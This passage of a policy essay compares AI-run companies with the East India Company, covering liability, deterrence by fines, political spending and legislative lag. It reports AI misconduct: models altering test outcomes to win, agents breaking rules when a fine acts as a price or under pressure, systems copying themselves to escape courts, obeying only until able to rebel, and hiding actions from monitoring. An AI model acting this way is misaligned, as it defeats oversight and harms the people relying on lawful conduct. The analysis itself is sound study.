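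Prison is harder to threaten, because most serious crimes require intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that courts cannot straightforwardly apply the concept of intent to an AI system. LoPucki gives the example of a founder who tells a program only to maximise profit. If the program later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it, though they might prove that the founder was reckless in starting the program.

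A legislature can avoid this problem by punishing people for failing to prevent a harm. American food and drug law already does so. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, over rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to show only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the infestation and had failed to, not that he had wanted it or caused it himself. His fine was $250. With a heavier penalty, the same rule would give the owner of an AI-run firm a strong reason to supervise its software. It would also punish some careful owners for acts they could not realistically have foreseen, and might encourage people to leave such firms without an owner.

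### Personal liability in AI law today

The main AI laws in force in 2026 penalize companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its 2025 law on frontier models. Neither law sets a separate penalty for executives.

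Officers of AI developers face personal liability mostly under laws written for other purposes:

- **Britain.** The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots. Senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to make their company answer the regulator's demands for information can go to prison for up to two years.
- **China.** Under the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine responsible individuals up to 1 million yuan and bar them from management posts. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company DiDi about 8 billion yuan under this and other laws, and its chairman and president 1 million yuan each.
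- **United States.** The statute used against Park also covers medical devices, including some AI software. Executives of any firm can face prosecution for lying to federal investigators or defrauding investors.

These laws give a government some power over executives who conceal information or mishandle data, but much less over an executive whose AI system breaks into another company when nobody told it to. The main American hacking statute punishes intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to find someone at the firm who intended the break-in.

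### Entities with a hired front

An ownerless entity may have no person behind it, or only someone it pays to sign documents. Supporters of Argentina's bill could reply that their non-human corporations would still involve people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, legal analyses of the draft found that even its most autonomous format needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

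The strongest argument for this arrangement is that the state always has someone to summon. A promoter with unlimited liability has good reason to check what the AI system will do before launching it. But the analyses tie that liability to the company's formation, and most of the harm an entity could do would come later. The representative remains after that, but may understand little of what the entity is doing.

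A front can take the blame, as one did for the Company in Bengal. After 1765 the Company left much of the government there to an Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan. The directors wanted someone to answer for lost revenue and for profiteering during the famine, so they had him arrested. An inquiry cleared him after about two years. Khan had real authority, unlike a person who merely signs an AI system's papers, but his arrest still did little to punish the Company men who had profited under him.

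### Whether a fine can deter an AI system

Harari and LoPucki think punishment largely fails when there is nobody to imprison. LoPucki adds that a program has no friends or relatives to shame it into stopping, and that it would pursue its own survival only as a means to some other goal. It could also escape a country's courts by starting a copy of itself elsewhere.

Bankruptcy is the one threat that remains, and Harari worries that an AI manager whose firm was close to insolvency might find ways to get around the law. He cites tests by Palisade Research in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, when likely to lose a competitive task, altered the outcome in their favour by means their designers had not anticipated.

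Arbel and colleagues reply that punishment can deter an AI system whether or not it feels fear or anything else, because a competent system will obey the law if breaking it would lose the system more money and computing power than it would gain. They also argue that punishing only humans would be like punishing Walmart for an employee's killing spree and letting the employee go free. The employee knows what he plans to do and can simply stop himself, whereas the company would have to watch all its employees.

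The two sides disagree less than they seem to. LoPucki says that nobody can deter such an entity from its goals, but distinguishes those goals from the particular means it uses, and most law concerns means. A state can tolerate a program whose goal is to sell as many phones as possible if fines keep it from selling stolen ones. Deterrence then depends on whether the entity has enough to lose, and a simple calculation shows why it often might not.

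Suppose an entity can gain *G* by breaking a rule, has a probability *p* of getting caught, and then faces a fine *F*. A court can collect no more than the assets *A* that it can reach. If the entity cares only about money and has moved the gain itself out of reach, the fine deters it only when

*p* × (the smaller of *F* and *A*) > *G*

Suppose an entity would gain $200,000 by breaking a rule, the chance of getting caught is 25% and the fine is $1 million. An entity with $2 million within the court's reach expects to lose $250,000, so it obeys. An entity with only $300,000 within reach expects to lose $75,000, so it breaks the rule. Raising the fine to $10 million doesn't change the second entity's decision, because the court can still take only $300,000. With these odds, no fine deters an entity with less than $800,000 within reach. An entity can deliberately lower *A*, the amount within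 the court's reach, by paying money out or moving it abroad. For an unregistered system whose wallet nobody can find, *A* is zero.

The result changes if a human officer can be punished. Suppose the person running the poorer entity owned it and would also spend a year in prison if caught. The threat would work if that person would pay more than $500,000 to avoid the year, since 25% of $800,000 is $200,000. Prison lets a state deter people who have little money, but the state loses that option with an ownerless entity.

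Arbel and colleagues could fairly object that the calculation leaves out future earnings. If getting caught also ended a business that expected to earn another $1 million, the poorer entity would stand to lose $1.3 million, or $325,000 on average, and would obey. But the threat of losing the business deters the entity only if the AI system cannot resume it under another name.

The penalty also has to fall on the AI system responsible. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, one of whom always takes the blame for the other. If the guilty twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister achieves nothing. They propose the A-corp as a solution because it would hold all the assets that its AI managers depend on. But those assets belong to human owners, who can take them out as dividends, and an AI manager that expects this has less reason to protect the assets. Arbel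 and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in part, and suggest that owners might let a successful manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

A system might also obey only until it was strong enough to ignore the courts. Arbel and colleagues answer that a lawful route to wealth makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal order they profit from. The first point seems right while courts can still seize most of what the system has. The second holds only if the other A-corps would not do better by joining the rebellion.

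Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how current models respond to fines by having twelve of them act as a purchasing assistant for a simulated company. The rules required the assistant to buy from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for toner cartridges, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the rule was a plain command with no stated penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time.

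The experimenters then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the amount the company would save. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for its Gemma 4 model. It fell less for five other models and did not change for another five. Some models had apparently treated the fine as a price. People sometimes do this too. In one study, parents collected their children late from daycare more often after the centres introduced a fine.

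This supports Arbel and colleagues on one point, since several models responded to a change in costs. But the change made them break a rule they would otherwise have followed, which suggests that a small fine can be worse than none. The models also did not calculate consistently. When the experimenters paired a large, likely fine with wording that called the rule optional, Gemini complied only 18% of the time, although the expected fine was well above the saving. The mixed message makes that result hard to interpret. The fine would also have fallen on the imaginary company, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an AI system with its own assets to protect would behave.

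### Building obedience in

If punishment is unreliable, developers could instead build AI systems that refuse to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues made this case in *Law-Following AI* (2025). *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises their view that an AI agent should reject illegal actions even when they would benefit the person it works for. The argument starts from the law on human agents such as employees, who must obey the law whatever their boss orders. This duty stops employers from profiting by having someone else commit their crimes. An AI agent that carried out every order would remove that protection.

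The proposal's main advantage is that it works without an officer to punish, assets to seize or any fear of punishment. A system with this training would refuse to bribe an official whether it worked for a startup, an ownerless entity or nobody, and a state would not have to catch it first. The Company's directors tried something similar when they asked their men to promise not to keep large presents, but they could not train them to want to keep the promise.

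The laws themselves are part of the difficulty. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that legislators wrote them for people, and that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be damaging when AI systems do it at great speed and scale. For example, many capable agents might learn to get round safeguards against financial market manipulation. An entity operating in four countries would also need to know which country's law to follow when the laws conflict.

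The other difficulty is making sure that an AI system trained to obey the law keeps obeying it. Okamoto and colleagues found that pressure from a manager or an employee could make AI agents break a rule in their instructions. Across more than 6,000 violations, the agents mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning 96% of the time, so they had rarely overlooked it. Instructions are a weaker method than training a model to obey the law, and the experiment included few leading commercial models, so better results may be possible. But a developer would have to do that training, and anyone with a copy of a published model could undo it. The people most likely to undo it are those who want an AI system to break the law for them, and if the entity has no owner, they could be gone before the system breaks the law.

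## Influence over the legislature

Parliament had to pass a law each time it took a power from the Company, and dozens of its members had made their money in India or through the Company's business in London.

### The East India interest

Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, counted the members of the Commons who had served in India or had close business ties to the Company as directors, shipowners or bankers, along with some of their relatives. The shares below are of all seats in the House, which had 558 until 1801 and 658 afterwards.

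| Date | East India members | Share of the Commons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1784 | 60 | 11% |
| August 1802 | 95 | 14% |
| October 1806 | 103 | 16% |
| 1830 election | 62 | 9% |
| By 1834 | 45 | 7% |

The count leaves out members who merely owned Company stock, usually another 60 to 100. So even in 1806, less than a third of the House had any of these ties. Philips finds that the directors' independence from ministers rose and fell with the number of East India members. This may be partly coincidence at the end of the period, because the Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the small boroughs where rich men had bought seats.

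The Company could also offer jobs. Between 1793 and 1812 its directors appointed about 40 civil servants, 240 army cadets and 30 assistant surgeons a year. Sold illegally, a civil post would have fetched about £3,500, and a director's yearly share of appointments £5,000 to £6,000. Most directors seem to have given the posts to family and friends instead. But 45 of the 110 men who served as directors between 1784 and 1833 also sat in Parliament, and Philips names two who used appointments to help keep their seats.

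Earlier, the Company had won goodwill by lending to the state. Rivals of the original company lent £2 million in return for a charter in 1698, and when the two companies merged, the new one lent another £1.2 million. In 1744 it lent £1 million at 3% interest, and Parliament extended its monopoly to 1780. After the rescue of 1773, the Company was usually the one asking the state for money.

### The defeat of Fox's India Bill

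In November 1783 Charles James Fox, who led a coalition government with Lord North, introduced a bill to transfer control of the Company from its directors to seven commissioners for four years. Nine assistants would have managed the trade under them. All sixteen nominees were friends of Fox and North or firm supporters of their government. Because the commissioners would have controlled appointments in India, opponents accused Fox of seizing the Company's patronage for his own party.

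The Company's shareholders opposed the bill almost unanimously, but its friends in Parliament were divided. Philips counts 58 East India members at the time, of whom 41 supported the government. Twelve of those 41 deserted the government over the bill, leaving Fox with 29, half of the East India members. The Commons passed the bill by 208 votes to 102.

George III then had Fox's bill stopped in the Lords. Three political managers had canvassed the peers and concluded that the Lords would reject the bill if the king made his dislike of it clear. One of the three, the merchant Richard Atkinson, also chaired the shareholders' committee against Fox. The king let peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy, and on 17 December they rejected it by 95 votes to 76. The king then dismissed the government and appointed William Pitt prime minister.

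Pitt's own first India bill failed in January 1784 by 222 votes to 214, and he called an election in March. John Robinson, another of the managers, advised him that about 72 seats were for sale. East India men took 20 of these, and at least 14 of those men supported Pitt. By July, 36 East India members supported Pitt and 14 supported Fox. Pitt's majority was well over a hundred, so he would have won without Indian fortunes, although Burke and others claimed that they had put him in office.

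The Company had helped to bring down a government, but eight months later it accepted a milder version of that government's reform in Pitt's India Act. Pitt consulted the directors and left them their trade and patronage, but the Act put their government of India under ministers. Philips calls it a "clever, dishonest bill" because its vague wording hid how much power the directors were losing.

### Why the Company's hold stayed partial

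The East India MPs rarely acted together except on Indian questions, and even then they often disagreed. The men who had made fortunes in India and the London shipowners who leased vessels to the Company had different aims. Those who had returned from India were split between friends of Warren Hastings, creditors of an Indian ruler, and others. Many also had loyalties outside the Company. When The Spectator sorted MPs by interest in January 1831, it cautioned that many were equally involved in conflicting interests.

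Ministers also stood to gain from interfering, because whoever controlled the Company's appointments could reward many supporters. Each party wanted the appointments and feared that the other would get them. This rivalry helped to defeat Fox and explains why Pitt left appointments with the directors, who kept them until 1853. Ministers still worked hard to influence the Company from inside. Robinson organised a government party among the shareholders, and Henry Dundas, who led the board of ministers that supervised the Company, used his influence over shareholders to get directors elected. By convention, his board also filled as many posts as the Company's chairman did.

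The monopoly also created enemies. Every British merchant outside the Company had a reason to want it ended, and cotton manufacturers wanted to sell more cloth in India. In 1793 Parliament made the Company set aside 3,000 tons of shipping a year for private traders. In Hansard's *East India Company's Affairs*, an MP said in 1813 that this had soon proved inadequate, and that Dundas, who had proposed it, had admitted as much to the directors. By then merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports were petitioning for open trade. Parliament opened most of the trade that year and the rest in 1833.

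The Company's profits and appointments gave it influence, but also gave others a reason to take its privileges away. A company with one kind of business, no rivals and nothing ministers wanted might have kept its powers longer.

### AI money in the elections of 2026

The AI industry spent heavily on the US elections of November 2026, and it too was divided. Because people run these companies and chose which candidates to back, this is evidence about AI developers, not AI-run entities.

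Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, favours light federal regulation. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funding at $125 million. A rival network, Public First, favours stricter regulation. Scripps News reports that its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

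NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| Network | Spent | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI.

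Leading the Future and Public First opposed each other most clearly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But NDTV Profit reports that the victory mobilised advocates of AI safety, and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

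Both networks spent much less after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. One exception was South Carolina, where two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

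Personal donations were often much larger than these. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. It describes the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. That is plausible, since two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. But voters had many other reasons to reject the president's party, so the result doesn't show how much AI mattered.

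The industry's money may still have been effective. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so a group that opposes regulation needs only 41 senators to block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election. The Company was in a weaker position, because a government with a majority in both houses of Parliament could pass any bill it wanted.

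Companies can also gain influence by supporting regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, which requires large developers to publish safety plans of a kind Anthropic already published. Such support can make a law possible while keeping it close to what the company already does. A company could also gain much from a bill's details. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits. Any developer with influence over those bodies would have had some influence over its own legal protection.

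Legislators may also want AI companies to be powerful. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that states and AI companies often strengthen each other, and that it is misleading to treat every dealing between them as a struggle for control. Pitt's treatment of the Company fits this view, since he wanted to direct its policy in India but was happy for it to go on governing there.

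### What an AI-run entity could do itself

There is very little direct evidence about AI-run entities in politics. They would lack patronage, one of the Company's main tools, because an organisation run by software has few jobs to offer politicians' relatives. They would have to rely more on money, argument and the usefulness of their services.

A registered entity could probably already spend money on American elections. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government can't limit what a corporation spends on its own political advertising. A corporation still can't give money directly to a candidate for federal office, but it can give as much as it likes to a super PAC. These rules depend on what kind of organisation is spending, and mostly not on how it reached its decision, so an American company whose AI manager chose to buy advertisements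 would seem to have the same rights as any other.

The main exception is the ban on foreign spending. It covers companies organised under foreign law, so one of Argentina's proposed non-human corporations could not legally spend on an American election. The corporation might set up an American subsidiary, but the election commission's rules bar foreign nationals from taking part in the subsidiary's decisions about political spending, so an American would probably have to make them.

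For a human-owned AI-run firm, none of this changes much, because the owners could spend the money themselves. An ownerless entity would raise a new constitutional question. The Court gave two kinds of reason for protecting corporate speech. The first, that corporations are associations of citizens who don't lose their rights by acting together, wouldn't cover an entity with no members. The second, that the public benefits from hearing arguments whatever their source, would apply equally to arguments from an AI system. A court could rule either way. A legislature might try to settle the matter by barring such entities from political spending when it creates them.

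In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, Brakel (2026) distinguishes "thin" personhood from "thick" and says corporations have only the thin kind, which excludes the vote and free speech. Corporations can't vote, but American ones already have considerable free-speech rights, so a state that gave an AI-run entity only the usual corporate rights might also give it political ones. Brakel also expects AI systems with free-speech rights to sue over even modest rules, such as a requirement to label what they write. An A-corp, the form that Arbel and colleagues propose, could presumably bring such a case because it can litigate in its own name.

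An unregistered system would have no political rights, and prosecutors would have nobody to charge if it ignored the rules. It could still try to persuade voters online, which requires neither a bank account nor registration.

AI systems appear to be very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experimenters compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

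The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. The donations make it less likely that participants were only changing their survey answers to please the experimenters.

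The experiments leave out much of politics. Participants had agreed to a text conversation, whereas most voters would close the chat window. Voters may also hear from several sides before election day, each using its own AI. And a legislator who meets a lobbyist wants to know how the lobbyist's client could help or hurt her, which is separate from how good the lobbyist's argument is.

Cost would not be much of an obstacle. If a conversation took 20 cents' worth of computing power, the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores would pay for 40 million conversations, in a district with fewer than 800,000 residents. The number of people willing to talk to an entity trying to influence such a race would limit it long before money did.

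### Whether states would still need their citizens

An AI-run entity might gain influence over a legislature without lobbying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the offices and fight in the army, so a government that neglects them becomes poorer and weaker, and they can strike or rebel. If AI systems did most of this work, a government could raise its revenue from AI-run businesses and ignore its citizens with little harm to itself. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each ministry or firm that replaced people with cheaper AI would slightly reduce the state's need for its citizens.

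If the argument is right, reclaiming powers would become harder well before people became unnecessary. Suppose AI-run firms paid 40% of a country's taxes, and one of them paid a quarter of that. Closing that firm would cost the treasury 10% of its revenue. Legislators might hesitate to do so even if the firm had never given any of them money.

The most obvious objection is that voters have power whether or not they work. Retired people do little paid labour, yet governments in most democracies are very careful with their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only while officials and soldiers carry out the result, and that AI could replace those people, as Forethought warns in its work on coups. The argument would then depend more on who controls the army and the civil service than on who pays taxes.

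Oil states offer some evidence, since their governments can fund themselves from an industry that employs few people. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens very little and give them little say in government. But Norway had a strong parliament before it found oil and still has one. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic or whether the undemocratic oil states would have been undemocratic without it.

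If citizens owned the AI-run firms, directly or through a public fund, they would still bear the taxes on those firms and would have wealth to defend themselves with. They would not have that protection if the entities had no owners. Citizens could also use their own AI systems to read bills, trace where money goes and organise, which would make it harder for a government to neglect them without being noticed.

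The Company's history suggests a further problem with the argument. A state's need for people's taxes protects them only if they can withhold the money or remove the government. The Company needed Bengal's taxes, but that did little for Bengalis during the famine, because they had no vote in London or Calcutta and the Company's soldiers made it dangerous to refuse payment. Citizens who can now withhold taxes or remove their government could lose those powers while the state still needs their work, or keep them after the state stops needing it.

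## The time a state needs to respond

Parliament passed its first serious statute on the East India Company eight years after the Company acquired the diwani. Even a legislature with no friends of the Company in it would have needed some of that time to learn what was happening in Bengal and agree on a remedy. A delay like this matters more the faster the organisation grows in the meantime.

### Parliament's pace and the Company's

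| Act | Years after the diwani of 1765 | Years after the previous act listed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | 8 | – |
| India Act, 1784 | 19 | 11 |
| Charter act, 1793 | 28 | 9 |
| Charter act, 1813 | 48 | 20 |
| Charter act, 1833 | 68 | 20 |
| Charter act, 1853 | 88 | 20 |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | 93 | 5 |

From 1793 to 1833 Parliament renewed the Company's charter for twenty years at a time, and at each renewal it could correct earlier laws. The Regulating Act, for example, had given the governor-general one vote on a council of five, and for about two years three hostile members regularly outvoted Hastings. In 1786 Parliament let Lord Cornwallis overrule his council, and the act of 1793 gave every later governor-general the same power.

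Parliament could take 13 years over a correction like this because the Company grew slowly. Most of its income in India was land tax, which depended on harvests, and its goods and orders travelled by ship. Going by the middle of the range of estimates, its army roughly quadrupled between 1769 and about 1805, doubling about every 18 years. At that rate, the army would have grown by about a third in the eight years before the Regulating Act.

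The delay cost Bengalis far more than it cost Britain. The famine came in the middle of those eight years.

### Growth during a delay

If something doubles every *d* months, then during a response lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

Some measurements of AI progress, discussed below, suggest a doubling time of about four months. At that rate, the measured quantity would grow to 2^(12/4) = 8 times its original size if a government took a year to respond. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, about 40 months later. In 40 months, the same rate would produce growth by a factor of 2^(40/4) = 1,024.

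| Doubling time | Lag of one week | Lag of one year | Lag of 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.04 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 8 months | 1.02 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 18 years (the Company's army) | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

The result for 40 months is very sensitive to the doubling time, which is one reason not to treat it as a forecast. A more basic reason is that the four-month figure describes the length of tasks AI systems can complete, not how much power they have. An agent that can finish a task eight times as long does not necessarily have eight times the money, customers or influence over a government.

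Those things run into physical and commercial limits. If the 300-megawatt data centre described earlier grew 1,024-fold, it would need about 307 gigawatts, several times Britain's peak electricity demand. Nobody could build the power stations or make the chips in 40 months. The system on four rented servers has much more room to grow, since 1,024 times its power use is only about 50 megawatts. But its rent would rise from $700,000 a year to about $717 million, and it would have to find enough customers to cover that. Its competitors would have better AI too, so it might have to cut its prices.

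The formula could also understate the danger at times. If a system can do every step of copying itself to new machines except one, a small improvement that lets it do that step could matter more than several earlier doublings.

### How fast AI is improving

The four-month figure comes from METR, which gives AI models tasks that people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon in METR's original chart doubled every four months.

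Individual measurements are very imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at METR's rate. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended.

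Critics also object to what METR measures. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar for work that has to be reliable, and that the chart covers only software tasks. Witkin says in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR had already acknowledged that its tasks leave out common difficulties, such as working with others or using a limited resource efficiently.

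METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This supports the critics' view that progress on tasks a computer can mark is weaker evidence of ability on tasks that need judgement.

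Figures from real work are lower but also rising. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete with 80% success take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour. Benchmark trends would have predicted tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times at OpenAI.

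A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months, but growth during any given delay would be the same. Naam's other finding matters more here because it concerns the growth rate. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trends predicted. But this finding rests on a few months of data from one company, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they delegated harder ones, growth would look slower than it was.

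Progress may also be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If a doubling time fell from four months to two, growth over a one-year lag would rise from 8-fold to 64-fold.

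Outsiders can't properly check how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap, and said it was hard to tell exactly how large the speedup was. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so other spending could still have contributed.

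### Slow laws and fast ones

The AI Act took 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and its rules began to apply only after that. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. December 2027 is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

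The EU postponed the rules much faster than it had made them. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* dates the proposed delay to November 2025, and Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that lawmakers fast-tracked it. The delay took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the EU had only given itself more time and left the act's excessive demands in place.

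Slowness had one advantage. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, so they added some. A law passed in six months would soon have needed amending.

Legislatures can act far faster in an emergency:

- In March 1933 the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, and President Roosevelt signed it, on the day it was introduced.
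- In February 2008 the British government announced that it would nationalise Northern Rock, a failing mortgage lender, and had a law to do so four days later.
- In March 2020 Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it.
- In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday and, in a single day, gave ministers power to direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces.

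In all four cases, waiting would obviously have done harm, because depositors were withdrawing their money, a virus was spreading, or furnaces would be hard to restart once they went cold. Each government wanted the law and had enough support to pass it quickly. The laws gave officials broad powers and left many decisions for later, and existing bodies such as the Treasury could start using those powers immediately.

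Officials had also done much of the work beforehand. The Treasury had been working on the American banking measures before Roosevelt took office, and the Coronavirus Act drew on a draft bill for a flu pandemic. Northern Rock had depended on emergency loans from the Bank of England for five months before ministers nationalised it. The lag in the formula should include those five months as well as the four days, and any time before anyone noticed the problem. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and no emergency statute could have shortened that delay.

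A government could adapt the British Steel law fairly easily for a human-owned, AI-run firm because it could instruct the owners. An ownerless entity might have only a hired representative who could not carry out the instructions. If the system were unregistered, Parliament could pass a law in a day but still need months to find out which computer hosts to send the orders to.

### The pauses of 2026

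AI developers stopped some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for a law. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

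OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that it resumed 11 days later, and The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that it now keeps models in training off the live internet. METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

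Anthropic delayed a training run even though no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended. It also decided to wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help build the next one.

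Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for that wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter 14-day period to competition and investor pressure. With a four-month doubling time, 14 days is about a ninth of a doubling and 90 days about three quarters.

In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Supporting a general slowdown is much easier than committing to stop particular work while a rival continues.

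These pauses are good evidence that managers can stop an AI company's work within days when they want to. OpenAI aims to stop some of it within about an hour. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. But people at these companies chose what to stop and when to restart. The owners of an AI-run firm could do the same if they had kept control of its accounts and computers. Nobody has shown who could do it for an entity without owners, or whether its AI manager would stop when a court ordered it to.

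### Whether AI could make states faster

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. But governments could use AI too. In 2025, British officials tested a program that sorts the public's responses to policy proposals, and the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI in drafting laws, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by 70%.

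With a four-month doubling time, every four months saved halves the growth, so even a modest saving would help. Suppose that drafting and analysis take 10 of the 40 months, and AI reduces them to one. The lag falls to 31 months and the growth factor from 1,024 to about 215. The other 30 months still account for most of the growth. Governments spend much of that time bargaining with each other, and better drafts would help only a little if the governments disagree about what the law should do.

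AI could probably save regulators more time than it would save legislators, because an agency that already has the power to act mainly needs to find and check evidence. However, the agency's AI might come from the company it is investigating.

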